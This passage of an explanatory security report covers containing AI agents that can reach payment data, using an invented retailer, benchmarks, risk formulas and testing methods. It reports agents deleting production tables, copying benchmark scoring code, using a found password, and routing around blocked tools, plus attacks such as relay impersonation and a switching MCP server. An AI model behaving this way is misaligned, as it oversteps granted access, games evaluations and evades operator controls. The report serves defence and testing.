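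In practice, the gateway is rarely the only destination an agent can reach. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) describes a design for agents that manage an organisation's servers, in which the agent is allowed to reach the gateway, the service that looks up network names and the provider of its language model. Data could leave through any permitted destination, as ZTAC's two failures showed.

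A list of permitted hostnames can also be less restrictive than it looks. According to an older version of Anthropic's sandbox guide, the built-in filter relies on the hostname a program supplies and does not inspect encrypted traffic. A program might therefore reach a destination that is not on the list. Allowing a large site where anyone can post also gives the agent somewhere to put data.

Some calls never cross the deployer's network, so its firewall can't block them. In OpenAI's agent service for developers, for example, OpenAI's systems call remote MCP servers. To close that route, the retailer would have to remove the servers from the agent's settings.

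### A route that everyone thought was closed

A route thought to be closed can be open. According to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026), a misconfiguration had left the internet connection open in all four of the incidents that Anthropic began to disclose in July 2026, although the prompts told the models they had no access. The false statement may have made matters worse by giving some of the models a reason to treat the real internet as part of a simulation.

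Anthropic also had trouble identifying the affected runs. Its first search relied on an AI agent and missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic discovered these transcripts in August while collecting material for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and found the fourth incident among them. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases of similar or worse severity.

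Anthropic believes that the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. So a deployer should test the isolation from the agent's side rather than rely on a diagram or a setting. Anthropic's sandbox guide tells users to ask Claude to run the test commands, because commands that users type themselves usually run outside the sandbox and so don't test it.

### Limits in the backend

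Restrictions on the agent's environment protect the data only if the deployer has thought of every route out. A rule in the backend applies to every request that reaches the backend, including requests by a route the deployer overlooked.

One such rule is to accept only the gateway's identity, so that the password in the workspace no longer works from the shell. The retailer must apply the rule to every account that can read payment data, since the agent could otherwise use any other login it finds.

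Podala Narasimha describes a version of this for Kubernetes, a system that runs an organisation's software across many machines. The agent has no network route to the server that controls the machines, and only the tool servers behind the gateway hold credentials for that server. The control server also refuses certain changes from agents' accounts, such as deleting a running service, so an agent that got around the gateway with a stolen token from one of those accounts still could not make them. The rule would not stop an agent that used a token from any other account. Podala Narasimha has not measured how well the design works.

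Even if the database accepts only the gateway's identity, the gateway can still request data such as card numbers through the raw SQL tool. The retailer can prevent this with limits inside the database.

Many databases let an administrator grant access to some columns of a table and withhold the rest. In PostgreSQL, for example, this statement gives an account three columns of the customers table:

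`GRANT SELECT (customer_id, name, address) ON customers TO support_agent;`

If the account has no other access to the table, the database refuses any query that uses the card number column, even one that a person has approved. This includes queries that only filter by card number, so it blocks the kind of inference that revealed a masked email address in the tests by Millstone and colleagues.

The administrator has to remove any broader permission first, because an account that can already read the whole table keeps that access regardless of the columns listed in the statement.

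Row limits restrict which records an account can see. The retailer could use them to limit a support agent to customers in one region. Limiting the agent to the customer in the current conversation is harder, because the database needs that customer's number. The gateway could supply the number with each connection, but an agent that can run raw SQL might be able to change it. A typed tool that takes the number from the retailer's own records would be safer.

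Database limits also have gaps. They do not remove a card number that a customer typed into a complaint, and they do not apply to exported or backup copies of the data. The database's owners and administrators can usually bypass row limits, and stored code may run with more access than the account that calls it. How well the limits prevent changes depends on the underlying permissions. Kaya and colleagues found that restricted accounts could still delete individual records.

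### What agents lose without a shell

The biggest drawback of closing routes may be that agents complete less work. Mak, Suresh and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Is Bash All You Need?* by giving two models the same office tasks with five different sets of tools. Bash is a common shell.

The first benchmark, TheAgentCompany, simulates a software company. Its 174 tasks involve several applications and simulated coworkers. The second, APEX-Agents, has 480 tasks in investment banking, consulting and corporate law. Most of these tasks require analysing files. The table shows average scores, which include partial credit.

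| Tools available | TheAgentCompany, Opus 4.8 | TheAgentCompany, GPT-5.5 | APEX-Agents, Opus 4.8 | APEX-Agents, GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed tools only | 44.9% | 45.3% | 41.1% | 39.8% |
| Programs restricted to the typed tools | 52.9% | 45.1% | 40.1% | 37.8% |
| Shell only | 69.4% | 67.1% | 48.5% | 44.6% |
| Shell and typed tools | 67.2% | 66.3% | 47.2% | 45.5% |
| Shell and tools the agent writes for itself | 67.1% | 66.4% | 46.9% | 45.9% |

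Agents scored 21.8 to 24.5 percentage points higher with only a shell than with typed tools on TheAgentCompany, and 4.8 to 7.4 points higher on APEX-Agents. They also used 19% to 72% fewer tokens with the shell and cost less in every comparison. With Opus 4.8 on TheAgentCompany, the average task cost $0.37 with the shell and $1.20 with typed tools.

Adding typed tools to the shell did not detectably improve the scores. An agent with an unrestricted shell therefore gains little performance from the gateway's tools, and a deployer can't count on the agent to choose them.

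Some of the shell's advantage comes from what the typed tools left out. Mak and colleagues wrote the 60 tools for TheAgentCompany themselves, and the tools did not cover everything the shell could reach. A better set might reduce that advantage. This fits the results from Bechard and colleagues, whose agents did as well with one tool that could send any request as with a terminal.

During development, Mak and colleagues also saw some agents with shells copy answers from the benchmark's public scoring code, or read the simulated coworkers' files instead of asking them questions. The researchers blocked access to the code and encrypted the files before the runs in the table. The shell kept its large lead in those runs, which suggests that a deployer can sometimes close a harmful route without losing the shell's benefits.

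### Programs that can call only approved tools

One compromise is to let the model write short Python programs that can call the approved typed tools, repeat calls and combine the results, but have no shell or other way to act. At the retailer, such a program could look up 50 orders and return only the late ones. The gateway would check each lookup as usual, and the other orders would never enter the model's context.

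These programs used 15% to 57% fewer tokens than separate tool calls but did little to improve scores. Averaged over both models, they scored 3.5 points higher than typed tools on TheAgentCompany (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 6.2). On APEX-Agents, they scored 1.5 points lower, a difference that could be due to chance. They scored below the shell on both benchmarks, by 21.2 points on TheAgentCompany and 7.7 on APEX-Agents. Mak and colleagues recommend these programs where security or compliance rules require a fixed set of tools, and the shell where the deployer can isolate it.

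An isolated shell might lose some of its advantage, because agents on TheAgentCompany often used the shell to contact other applications directly. If the gateway is the only exit, those requests have to go through its tools, and the results might be closer to those of the restricted programs. On APEX-Agents, the shell mostly worked on files already in the workspace, so an isolated shell would probably keep more of its benefit there. Mak and colleagues did not test either case behind a gateway, and newer models may handle typed tools better than the two they used.

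### Closing the retailer's routes

The retailer's customer lookup is already governed. The table shows how the retailer could close the nine open routes to payment data, and the drawbacks or remaining gaps each change would have.

| Open route | How to close it | Cost or remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| Raw SQL tool | Remove the tool account's access to payment columns | Finance reports need another tool; complaints may still contain card numbers |
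| Shell connection to the database | Put the agent in a container whose only exit is the gateway; have the database refuse other connections | Scripts that connect directly stop working |
| Nightly export | Keep it out of the container, or supply a version without payment fields | Someone must keep the reduced version up to date |
| Second tool server | Remove it and offer its useful functions through the gateway | A server that the model provider calls needs a separate change |
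| Logged-in browser | Keep the agent away from staff browsers | Staff must do browser-only tasks themselves |
| Cloud administration tool | Remove the tool and revoke its key | Someone else must manage the infrastructure |
| Error logs | Keep them out of the container | The agent can no longer use them to investigate faults |
| Finance department's agent | Send its requests through the gateway and apply the support agent's limits to them | Some legitimate questions about payments need a person |
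| Automation scripts in the order system | Remove permission to create them | Tasks without a suitable tool will fail |

The container closes six of the nine routes, provided that it holds no copies of the data and the gateway is its only exit. The column limits close the raw SQL route. They would also keep card numbers from the shell if the container's network settings failed, provided that the agent logged in with the same restricted account. The last two routes use channels that the retailer permits, so the container does not affect them, and the retailer has to change those permissions to close them.

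The agent can keep its shell for working on files inside the container. It will depend on the gateway's tools for everything else, so the retailer should review the tasks that fail and add typed tools for the common ones. Otherwise, staff will have a reason to ask for the old access back.

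## How should a deployer estimate and test the risk that remains?

The invented retailer has a plan to close the nine open routes to its payment data, but it does not yet know whether the changes work. Residual risk is the risk left after accounting for existing safeguards. A deployer can estimate it one route at a time, then test the routes to find where the estimate is wrong.

### From a list of routes to a decision

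A deployer should start with the effect it wants to prevent, because a list of the agent's tools can leave out other ways to cause it. bengreenberg's *Your Agent Has a Side Door* retells a conference story about an employee whose agent had no email tool but sent a message through Outlook by writing a script that used the employee's own access.

The method has five steps:

1. **Name the data and the forbidden effect.** "The agent must not read payment data" is specific enough to test, while "the agent must be secure" is not.
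2. **List the routes.** For each one, bengreenberg also recommends writing down whose identity the backend would see, because that determines what the backend allows.
3. **Mark each route as governed, blocked or open.** A route that nobody has checked counts as open.
4. **State the evidence for each mark.** A test result is better evidence than a setting or a diagram.
5. **Decide what to do.** The deployer can close the route, remove the data, limit the damage or accept the risk.

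The table applies the last three steps to four of the retailer's routes, with invented results.

| Route to payment data | Mark | Evidence | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shell connection to the database | Blocked | Test connections from the agent's container failed | Close the route, and keep testing it |
| Nightly export | Blocked | A search of the container found no copy | Remove the data from the agent's environment |
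| Complaints in which customers typed card numbers | Open | The gateway's masking missed 3 of 50 planted numbers | Limit the damage by capping lookups and deleting old card numbers |
| Questions to the finance department's agent | Governed | Test questions returned no payment data, but nobody can try every question | Accept the risk for three months |

The retailer marks the complaints as open even though they pass through the gateway, because the agent can still read some of the card numbers in them.

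### What an agent is meant to do and what it can do

The marks can reveal that an agent has more access than its job requires. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (Salomon, Shaked and Noga, 2026) proposes managing this excess access as a vulnerability in its own right. A CVE is a public identifier for a flaw in a particular product, which the supplier can usually fix with an update. Excess access has no CVE because every component may be working as designed.

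Salomon and colleagues compare an agent's mandate with its effective authority. The mandate is what the user's instructions and the organisation's rules authorize for a task. The effective authority is everything the agent can cause with its tools, credentials and network access, except what the controls reliably prevent.

In one anonymized case, three developers had turned off approval prompts for coding agents that could reach production databases. Two of the agents deleted tables in those databases. The developers had just created these temporary tables and planned to rebuild them, so the organisation lost nothing and did not treat the deletions as incidents. But no control would have distinguished a temporary table from a critical one before the deletion.

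Salomon and colleagues recommend keeping one lasting record for the exposure itself, because a team that only reviewed alerts would have found each deletion harmless, closed the alert and left the access in place. The record lists the affected agents and credentials, the effect they could cause, the evidence and the person responsible for a fix. If the organisation accepts the risk, the record also names who accepted it and when the acceptance expires. The team closes the record only after retesting every affected configuration.

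The three work for a company that sells security technology for coding agents, and they have not tested whether such records lead to faster fixes. Still, their case shows that a harmless outcome is weak evidence that a configuration is safe.

### A worked estimate

Suppose the retailer has one open route left, and its agent makes 100 unsafe attempts to read payment data. Some attempts follow instructions in hostile messages, and others happen because a task seems to need a masked field. All the numbers here are invented.

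- 80 attempts go to the gateway first, and 20 go straight to the open route.
- The gateway blocks 95% of its 80 attempts, which is 76. The other 4 succeed.
- After a block, a quarter of the 76 attempts, or 19, move to the open route.
- The open route now has 39 attempts. Of these, 90% succeed, which is about 35.

In total, about 39 of the 100 attempts succeed. The gateway's own log would show only that it had blocked 76 of 80.

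The general formula is:

*successes = N × [g(1 − b) + (1 − g + g × b × m) × s]*

Here *N* is the number of unsafe attempts, *g* is the share that reach the gateway first, and *b* is the share of those that the gateway blocks. *m* is the share of blocked attempts that move to the open route, and *s* is the success rate there.

With a perfect gateway, 20 attempts would still go straight to the open route and another 20 would move there after being blocked. Of those 40, 36 would succeed. If the retailer instead closed the open route and left the gateway as it was, only 4 attempts would succeed, or perhaps 5 if the 20 that had started on the open route tried the gateway.

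The formula counts successful attempts but doesn't measure the harm they do. A failure at the gateway might disclose one customer's record, while an agent that opened the nightly export would get every customer's. The retailer should multiply the successes on each route by the number of records each success exposes.

### Which inputs are measurements and which are guesses

The table shows how the result changes when one input varies and the others stay the same.

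| Input | Values tried | Successes per 100 attempts | How the retailer could find the value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share that reach the gateway first (*g*) | 95% to 50% | 30 to 58 | Rough estimate from trials with the agent |
| Share that the gateway blocks (*b*) | 99% to 90% | 37 to 42 | Measure it by sending forbidden calls to the gateway |
| Share of blocked attempts that move (*m*) | 19% to 64% | 35 to 66 | Rough estimate from trials in which the agent meets a refusal |
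| Success rate on the open route (*s*) | 60% to 100% | 27 to 43 | Measure it by trying the route |

The values for *m* are the two models' rates in OpenAI's access-warning test. An agent that looks for another route may not find one, so these values could be too high for a system with few open routes.

The gateway's block rate is the easiest input to measure, but over these ranges it affects the result least. The inputs that matter more depend on what the agent does, which varies with the model, the task and the reason for the attempt. The number of attempts, *N*, is mostly a guess, because the gateway can't count attempts that use other routes and nobody can predict how many attackers will try.

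The formula is therefore better for comparing remedies than for predicting incidents. For every value in the table, closing the open route prevents more successes than perfecting the gateway.

### Attempting the forbidden effect

The most direct test is to try to read payment data by every route on the list, including the blocked ones. A tester runs a script from inside the agent's environment with every tool and credential the agent has. This shows whether a route is available, but not whether the agent would take it. To test that, the retailer needs to give the agent an ordinary task, refuse one of its requests and let it choose what to do next. Both kinds of test should run on a copy of the system with fictitious customers, so that a successful attempt harms nobody.

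The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with agencies in the US, UK, Canada and New Zealand, recommends regularly testing whether an agent can bypass its safeguards, including monitors and human approval. It also recommends sampling several responses to the same prompt, because a single run may not show everything an agent will do.

A test that finds nothing may be broken. Before relying on a clean result, the tester should open a route on purpose and confirm that the test detects it.

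Marked records help testers detect leaks they might otherwise miss. The retailer can add fictitious customers with unique card numbers to its database, and use different numbers in the export, the backups and the error logs. It then searches the agent's context, replies, saved files and outgoing traffic for those numbers. If one turns up, the retailer knows which copy of the data the agent read.

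Marked records are much better at detecting bulk access than at detecting a single lookup. If one record in 50 is marked, an agent that reads one random record has a 2% chance of reading a marked one, while an agent that reads the whole table is certain to. A search for exact numbers also misses a card number that the agent has encoded or split up.

### Comparing the backend's log with the gateway's

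The backend may log an access that went around the gateway, so the retailer can compare the two logs:

*unmatched accesses = accesses in the backend's log − accesses made by calls the gateway forwarded*

An unmatched access may have an innocent explanation, such as an accountant checking a payment. If the retailer cannot find one, the access probably came through an open route.

Matching is easier if the gateway has its own database account and attaches an identifier to each call for the database to record. Without an identifier, the retailer has to match entries by time and customer number, and could mistake a query from the shell for part of a legitimate lookup. The NSA recommends logging every tool call with its exact parameters and the identities involved, plus a hash of the result where feasible. That detail helps with matching, but it means the log needs protection too.

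Before the retailer closed its routes, this comparison could have revealed the shell's connections to the database. Similar comparisons with the ticket system's and cloud provider's logs could have revealed the second tool server and the cloud administration tool. The comparison would have missed the nightly export and the error logs, because reading a copy creates no entry in the database's log. It would also have missed the raw SQL tool and the finance department's agent, because their calls go through the gateway and so the logs match. The agent's clicks in a staff member's browser would have looked like that person's own work.

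Log comparison also depends on both logs recording the right caller. Alzahrani and Alaskar (2026), in *Can the Audit Trail Be Trusted?*, tested this in Connexin, a clinical research system they had built, which had passed its own checks. Each agent ran in its own container and could contact the others only through a relay, which checked every message against routing rules and kept a log.

The researchers then scripted 12 attacks by a compromised agent and ran 11 of them 100 times each, leaving out one that did not apply to the original system. All 500 attempts to bypass the relay or break its rules failed, but the other 600 attempts succeeded, including those to impersonate another agent, read its messages and read the whole log.

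In all 100 impersonations, the log named the impersonated agent instead of the attacker, because the relay accepted whatever sender name a message contained. The log recorded nothing when the attacker read another agent's messages.

Alzahrani and Alaskar then gave each agent its own credential, restricted access to messages and the log, and removed the route to the internet. All 1,200 attempts failed against this version, and the log recorded which agent had made each refused impersonation attempt. The changes to the relay took about 80 lines of code and added about 0.23 milliseconds per message. The experiment used scripts instead of a language model, so it shows what a compromised agent could do but doesn't measure how often a model would do it.

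The retailer also has to keep the agent from altering the evidence. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend giving agents no write access to logs and holding any request to delete a log until a person reviews it. They also recommend using several independent monitoring systems to check agents' reports against system logs.

### Using failed tests to set the limits of a guarantee

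A deployer that finds a bypass and cannot fix it can still make an honest guarantee by excluding the affected route from it. Li and colleagues did this with SpecHarness. In 1,628 tests, they found 11 bypasses, all on paths or surfaces (ways for the agent to act) that they excluded from the guarantee.

The overall failure rate was 0.7%, but it varied by type of test. Bypasses succeeded in 4 of 132 tests (3.0%) that used programs started by other programs. None succeeded in 880 tests of direct access, malformed requests, and tokens that had expired or were used outside their scope. A deployer should report each type separately, because adding easy tests lowers the overall rate without making the system safer.

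The absence of bypasses on the covered surfaces is weaker evidence than it may seem, because Li and colleagues used these tests to decide which surfaces to cover and excluded any with an unresolved bypass. A stronger check would set the limits of the guarantee first and then run new tests, preferably with testers who had not helped set those limits.

### What zero failures can prove

Suppose the retailer runs 288 trials and the agent never obtains payment data. The true failure rate could still be above zero. The Wilson interval, a standard way to express this uncertainty, contains every true rate *p* that satisfies:

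*(observed rate − p)² ≤ z² × p(1 − p) / n*

Here *n* is the number of trials, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With no failures, the observed rate is zero, so the left side is *p²*. Dividing both sides by *p* and rearranging gives the upper bound:

*p ≤ z² / (n + z²)*

For 288 trials, this is 3.84 / 291.84, or about 1.3%.

| Trials with no failures | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
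| 20 | 16.1% |
| 100 | 3.7% |
| 288 | 1.3% |
| 1,000 | 0.4% |
| 10,000 | 0.04% |
| 38,400 | 0.01% |

A rate of 1.3% would be too high for many uses. If the agent faced 1,000 similar situations a month, it could disclose payment data about 13 times.

The bound applies only to situations like those in the trials. The 288 audit-log trials by Kaya and colleagues give the same 1.3% bound for use of the planted password, but the agents never saw the password in those trials. When agents saw it in other tasks, they used it 23% of the time. A deployer who took 1.3% as the chance that an agent would misuse a password it had found would have badly underestimated the risk.

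The bound also assumes the trials are independent. Alzahrani and Alaskar report a 95% interval of 96% to 100% for their 100 successful impersonations. But the script sent nearly the same request each time to software that never checked the sender's name, so a few runs would have been almost as informative as 100. The retailer will learn more from trials that vary the task, the wording and the available tools.

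An attacker who adapts makes the bound unusable. The trials sample from a fixed set of situations, while an attacker searches for one that the set left out. Even if every attack had an independent 1.3% chance of success, an attacker with 15 attempts would have about an 18% chance of succeeding at least once:

*1 − (1 − 0.013)¹⁵ ≈ 0.18*

A real attacker can also learn from each failure and repeat a method once it works. The success rate may then be close to 100%, whatever the earlier trials showed. Skilled testers who adapt as they go can find more weaknesses than a fixed set of trials, but if they find none, that does not give a reliable upper bound on the success rate either.

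The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents can change their behaviour during an evaluation. They also say that current evaluations can be sensitive to small changes in wording and only partly reproduce real conditions.

### Planning for recovery

Because tests will miss some routes, the retailer also needs a plan for when the agent does damage through one of them. To recover from a deletion, it needs backups that the agent cannot reach, unlike those PocketOS lost along with its database. The retailer should keep its backups under a separate account whose credentials never enter the agent's environment, and test from that environment that the agent can neither read nor delete them. It should also practise restoring the backups and check for anything the restoration leaves behind, such as an administrator account that the agent created.

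Restoring a backup cannot undo a disclosure. If the agent reads card numbers, the retailer can inform customers and its payment provider, revoke any exposed credentials and use the logs to work out whose records were involved. It can limit the damage in advance by storing fewer card numbers.

The retailer should also find and close the route before it turns the agent back on. NIST's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), co-written with the NSA and CISA, lists verifying and strengthening containment before an agent resumes work among its ten voluntary practices. Others cover testing monitors and preserving evidence. The practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, but may also apply to deployers.

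NIST and its partners define a control incident as an agent taking significant actions, without instructions from its operator or an attacker, that compromise the operator's controls. This definition would include an agent that used a stray password to finish its task but not one that did so because of prompt injection, and the retailer's plan needs to cover both cases.

### Testing again after a change

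Test results can become outdated when the system changes. A new tool can add a route, and a new model may try the existing routes more or less often. The retailer should repeat the scripted tests whenever tools, credentials, permissions or network settings change, and repeat the trials with the agent whenever its model, instructions or tools change.

Tools can also change without the retailer doing anything. The NSA warns that a trusted MCP server can often gain new capabilities or access to more data without a new approval. In one demonstration, a malicious server showed a harmless instruction when the user installed it, then switched to a harmful one after its second use. The agency recommends keeping an inventory of agents and tools with their versions, scanning the network regularly for unauthorized servers, and comparing each scan with the last.

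### Official guidance in 2026

In joint guidance that CISA (2026) announced on May 1, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access to sensitive data. They recommend starting with little access and autonomy, and expanding both only as evaluations support it. Until security practices and standards mature, they want deployers to put resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency. By this standard, the retailer should keep payment data away from its support agent altogether rather than rely on masking.

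The agencies tell organisations to fit these measures to their existing approach to risk, so each deployer still has to decide what failure rate it can accept.

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, covers the same problem under the name "excessive agency". According to Salomon and colleagues, OWASP's 2025 guidance attributes the problem to excessive functionality, permissions and autonomy, and recommends remedies including least privilege, confirmation of high-impact actions and complete mediation. The joint guidance also refers readers to OWASP's top ten risks for agentic applications for 2026.

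More detailed US guidance is in preparation. NIST (2026) is developing sets of security controls for different kinds of AI system. The volume on agents is planned last, and the agency expects to finalize the whole series in 2027. A separate draft from NIST (2026), published on November 9 and open for comment until December 18, classifies attacks on agentic systems and ways to mitigate them.

### Wording an honest assurance claim

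"Our AI agent cannot access payment data" is a claim about every route, including those that nobody has found, and no set of tests can prove it. A claim that the retailer can defend would state what it tested, what it found, what it left out and when the claim expires. If its changes and tests went as described above, it could write:

> On December 5, 2026, the retailer tested the ten known routes by which its support agent could read customers' payment data. The tests ran from inside the agent's environment, with every tool and credential the agent has. The gateway's customer lookup removes payment fields, and the database does not let the SQL tool's account read them. No test returned data from those fields. However, customers sometimes type card numbers into complaints, and the gateway's masking missed 3 of 50 planted numbers, so the agent may see some real ones. The finance department's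 agent might also disclose payment data in reply to a question that the tests did not include. The head of customer support has accepted both risks until March 5, 2027. In 288 more trials with varied tasks, the agent met a refusal and never obtained payment data by another route. If future cases resemble those trials, the failure rate is probably below 1.3%. This figure does not apply to an attacker who adapts to the retailer's defences. This statement does not cover routes that the retailer has not found, or an attack that takes over the gateway, the database or the agent's container. It expires on March 5, 2027, or earlier if the agent's model, tools, credentials or permissions change.
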